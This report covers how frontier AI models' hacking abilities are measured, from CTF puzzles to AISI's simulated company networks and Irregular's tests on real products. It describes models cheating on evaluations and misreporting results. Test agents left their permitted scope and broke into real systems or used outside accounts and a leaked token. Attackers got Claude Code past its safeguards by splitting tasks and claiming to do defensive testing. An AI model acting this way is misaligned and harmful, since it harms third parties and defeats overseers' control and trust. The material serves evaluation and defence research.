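Warnings are the easiest remedy. In Dreadnode's tests, a mild warning cut the share of passes that involved cheating from 37.1% to 14.7%, and a severe one cut it to 5.9%. Eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating under the severe warning. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published results.

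Cutting off internet access would stop agents from looking up answers, but it would also remove a resource that real attackers use. CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and install programs, which are ordinary parts of the work. It now runs its coding tests offline and lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. This is a reasonable compromise because an attacker can read a manual but will rarely find a published walkthrough for the network under attack.

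In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) let agents search the web but filtered known write-ups out of the results. They also divided each of ten puzzles into steps and used transcripts to give credit for the steps an agent completed. This can distinguish between models that fail every puzzle, which would all score zero if only flags were counted. The best of ten models completed 35% of the steps on average. They excluded the most expensive models to control costs, so the result does not measure the best available agents.

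## Cyber ranges and real systems: how far exercise scores carry over

An agent that solves a CTF puzzle without cheating has still only solved an exercise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, has gradually made its exercises more like real attacks. Its first published results, in 2024, came mostly from puzzles for students. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were breaking into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed.

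### From school puzzles to expert tasks

AISI ran its first published tests in April 2024 (*Fourth progress report*), and Tech.eu covered the findings on 20 May (*AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). AISI tested five publicly available models, which it identified only by colours. They attempted 83 challenges from picoCTF, 12 from a contest for university students, and 10 that experts had written privately for the institute. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

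The strongest models solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges. On the university set, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file but made no progress in any other category. The models did about as well on the private challenges, so AISI thought it unlikely that leaked solutions explained the scores. However, ten challenges are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from leaks. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on ten challenges has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

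GPT-4o, released after AISI's April tests, solved only 19% of OpenAI's high-school tasks. Either the two sets of "high-school" tasks differed a lot in difficulty, or the two harnesses were very different.

AISI now sorts its CTFs into four skill levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An expert task requires ten years of experience, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

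In December 2024, the institute tested OpenAI's o1 together with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The American team used the 40 public tasks in Cybench, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the tasks (18), while the best older model solved 35% (14). o1 solved everything the older models did, so the two differed on only four tasks, all solved by o1. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favor the same model about one time in eight.

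The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The published figures for its apprentice level conflict. The summary gives 36% for o1 and 46% for the best older model, while the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives 46% for both. At the non-expert level, the technical report gives 79% for o1 and 90% for the best older model. o1 led on the American tasks but did not lead at either of these levels on the British ones, whichever apprentice figure is right. A single set of CTFs would therefore have given a misleading picture of its progress.

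No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### Task length and its doubling time

AISI also measures progress by how long its tasks take people. It timed human experts working through more than a third of the tasks in its "narrow" suite of self-contained hacking problems, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI then uses a model's results to calculate its time horizon, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

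If the horizon starts at L and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate of 4.7 months by February 2026. These estimates correspond to yearly growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9, respectively. Leaving any one model out of the calculation keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

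Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend, and it can no longer use its suite to find out, because even the longest task, at 12 hours, is too short to show where such models begin to fail. Estimates for the longest tasks also depend on just six tasks, for which AISI has only a few human timings.

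### What a simulated network adds

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved from CTFs to cyber ranges. A CTF usually runs on a few Linux machines that can all reach each other, so a player can quickly see every possible target. A company's network is divided by firewalls and runs several operating systems. An intruder has to explore it piece by piece, and a document found in one part may explain how another part works.

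Much of this exploration leads nowhere. CTF organisers leave out most of the false trails and tedious searching because they would bore players, but Ghanem thinks these are probably among the real bottlenecks for an attacker. CTFs also rarely include the monitoring that a company uses to catch intruders. Ghanem would probably check a model's ability to avoid detection first.

Good ranges are scarce, partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges are for training staff and tend to teach one weakness at a time, with little to confuse the learner. AISI therefore built its own ranges, but these still leave out the start of an attack because the intruder begins with some access to the network.

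A range also tests whether a model can use its skills in sequence, which o3 failed to do on OpenAI's range. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models that do well on separate tasks also often fail to recover from their own errors. Irregular argues that single-task tests therefore underestimate operational risk. But a test that hides such failures would make a model look more capable than it is, so single-task tests seem to overestimate the risk instead.

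### The Last Ones

AISI's first simulated company network is called The Last Ones. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

In a long sequence like this one, a small improvement in skill can greatly increase how often a model finishes. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps and no retries would finish 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Agents on the range can retry, so their completion rate rises less steeply with skill, but the effect helps explain how models could go from never finishing to finishing often within a few months.

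Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could be due to chance.

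The Last Ones represents a small and weakly defended company. Nobody on the network was looking for intruders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack vulnerable networks of this kind once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that designing, building and securing it took five months.

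AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models it tested solved the range in every completed run.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Twelve successes in a row show that the model's success was not a fluke, but they do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about 5% of the time.

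AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen before in its ranges. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

Some coverage contrasted the five months it took to build the test with the five hours the attack took. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it, and doesn't show how human attackers would have done. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

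AISI cautions that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user could do. OpenAI said AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and that the company then launched it with tighter safeguards for high-risk requests. AISI also notes that the test network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. According to AISI, these differences give an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

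A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of that level partly concerns new attacks on well-defended targets. Zero Energy shows that the models can find their own route through a carefully secured network, but a well-defended company would normally also have people responding to alarms.

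### Current products with no planted flaws

Zero Energy had no planted route, but testers had still designed the network. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark instead uses ordinary, current software and hardware, usually with the normal defences in place. The agent receives a goal, such as running code that the system should block, and has to work out how to achieve it. Success may require exploiting a new flaw, or a known one in a realistic set-up.

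Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a larger set of 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

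GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed most of the medium and hard ones. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before testing, and its predictions do not match these results well. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on the rest. Like OpenAI's CTF tiers, the difficulty labels reflect what experts expected, which may differ from what is difficult for models.

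A score of 38% would be unimpressive in a CTF, but here each success means the model broke the security of a product people use. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a popular database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. For the browser, Irregular had turned off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to defeat, which makes that result less serious. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible for the products.

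In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a recent software fix to attack a copy that did not yet have it. Developers had fixed the flaw 55 minutes before the test began. The model noticed the change, recognised that it might concern security, and completed an attack on the old version five hours after the fix. The fix reached users in a new release four days later. CTF scores don't measure this kind of risk, because it depends on how slowly people install fixes as well as on the model's skill.

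Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the model had a perfect record on Zero Energy. These results are compatible because the tests have different requirements. A FrontierCyber challenge fixes the product and the goal, so the agent cannot switch to an easier target, whereas an intruder attacking a network can choose among several targets and may need only the weakest.

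### Tests that reached real systems

To find the limits of a model's ability, testers reduce its safeguards and tell it to attack, so a mistake in their set-up can expose real systems. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases in August, separate from the July breach of Hugging Face.

One incident occurred during a CTF-style exercise at Irregular. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The invented target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and then operated the site using login details it had found.

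The other case involved one of AISI's ranges. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they could do on the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models left the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. While looking for a way into the range, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside services and used an access token that another agent had left in public. AISI noticed the activity three days after the tests began and contained it within about an hour.

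Anthropic initially reported three similar incidents. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the company's models entered real organisations' systems from a test environment they had been told was an offline simulation.

These incidents are weak evidence of exceptional skill. The intrusion at Irregular did not require escaping a secure environment or exploiting an unknown flaw. The incidents do show that some real systems are easier to break into than exercise targets.

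They are also weak evidence of an intention to cause harm, because testers had told the models to attack something and had sometimes told them that everything around them was simulated. The events at AISI are more worrying in this respect, because GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside services that it did not need for the task, although its instructions were unclear about whether it could. A model can evidently overstep its boundaries while pursuing a legitimately assigned goal.

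CTF scores measure what a model can do, but estimating how often it will do something harmful takes a different kind of test. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in which the model created false identities and submitted malicious code to imitation open-source projects, without touching real systems. The percentage depends on the situations AISI chose, so it doesn't predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But two models with identical CTF scores could differ greatly on such a test, and the one that attacked more readily would be more dangerous to deploy as an agent.

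### A state-backed campaign

People have also deliberately used models to attack real organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. It got around the model's safeguards partly by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests.

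Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers mainly used widely available security tools. The model's reports also exaggerated its results and sometimes included login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and a percentage of "work" is hard to define. Still, no model completed The Last Ones until the following April, so a model can contribute to real break-ins before it can finish a simulated attack alone.

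### Why exercise scores may overstate the risk

GPT-5.6 Sol's performance fell sharply when testers stopped planting flaws for it to find. It solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard "atomic" challenges, which have a single objective, at least once. It solved 7 of 11 longer scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. It solved about 10% of FrontierCyber's original set, which uses real products with no planted flaws. Someone who knew only the atomic results would have expected a far more dangerous model. The real products may also have been harder to attack for other reasons, so the absence of planted flaws may not explain the whole drop.

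The lack of defenders is a more serious problem, because even Zero Energy did not solve it. Irregular's atomic challenges include a group on evasion, in which the model has to avoid existing security and monitoring tools. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion, so the newer model hardly improved there, although it was much better at breaking into systems.

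RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models in environments with active defenders. AISI has said it will add monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. Such tests would show whether a model adapts after defenders find it, which tests on a static network cannot measure.

Sceptics also argue, in a point cited by Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do. The developer's safeguards may have stopped some attacks, victims do not always discover or disclose attacks, and criminals may take time to adopt a new tool.

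### Why they may understate it

A model's score also depends on how much computing the tester lets it use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's two original ranges. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped.

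AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more. AISI's time-horizon estimates allow only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit to compare new models with old ones. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published horizons are therefore useful for following a trend, but they underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

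Cost is unlikely to stop such an attacker. A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, much less than several days of an expert's time. In their 2024 tests of o1, US AISI and UK AISI likewise spent significantly less on each task than a person would have cost, and they warned that this might have made their results too low.

A weak harness can also hide ability. GPT-4o, for example, went from solving 26 InterCode-CTF tasks to solving 71 with a better harness. The version of o1 that the two institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their harness and reran everything, but they expected users with more time to find further improvements. AISI similarly warned that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy.

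To deal with this problem, Irregular tries several harnesses on FrontierCyber and reports the success rate of the best one. This is a sensible way to estimate danger, because an attacker would also keep whatever worked. But it makes the scores hard to compare with those of testers who used a single simple harness.

Attackers can also build on each other's work. RAND saw one model save time and money by using the progress another model had left behind when it attacked the same system. Most benchmarks give every agent a fresh copy of the target, which is necessary for a fair comparison but removes this advantage. A real organisation that has only partly cleaned up after one intrusion may be easier for the next attacker to compromise.

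Most published scores come from models working alone, whereas a criminal group can include skilled people. AISI has studied this less formally. Ghanem describes sessions in which an expert gives the model hints between its steps on a difficult CTF to find out how much help it needs. The method can show that a model needs only one more idea to solve a challenge, but it produces an expert's judgement instead of a score.

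In OpenAI's range tests, o3 succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the code, which gives a rough indication of how much human help could matter. A skilled attacker might be able to write that part. However, the testers already knew the solution and could give the model exactly what it was missing, so a human partner would probably add less against an unfamiliar target.
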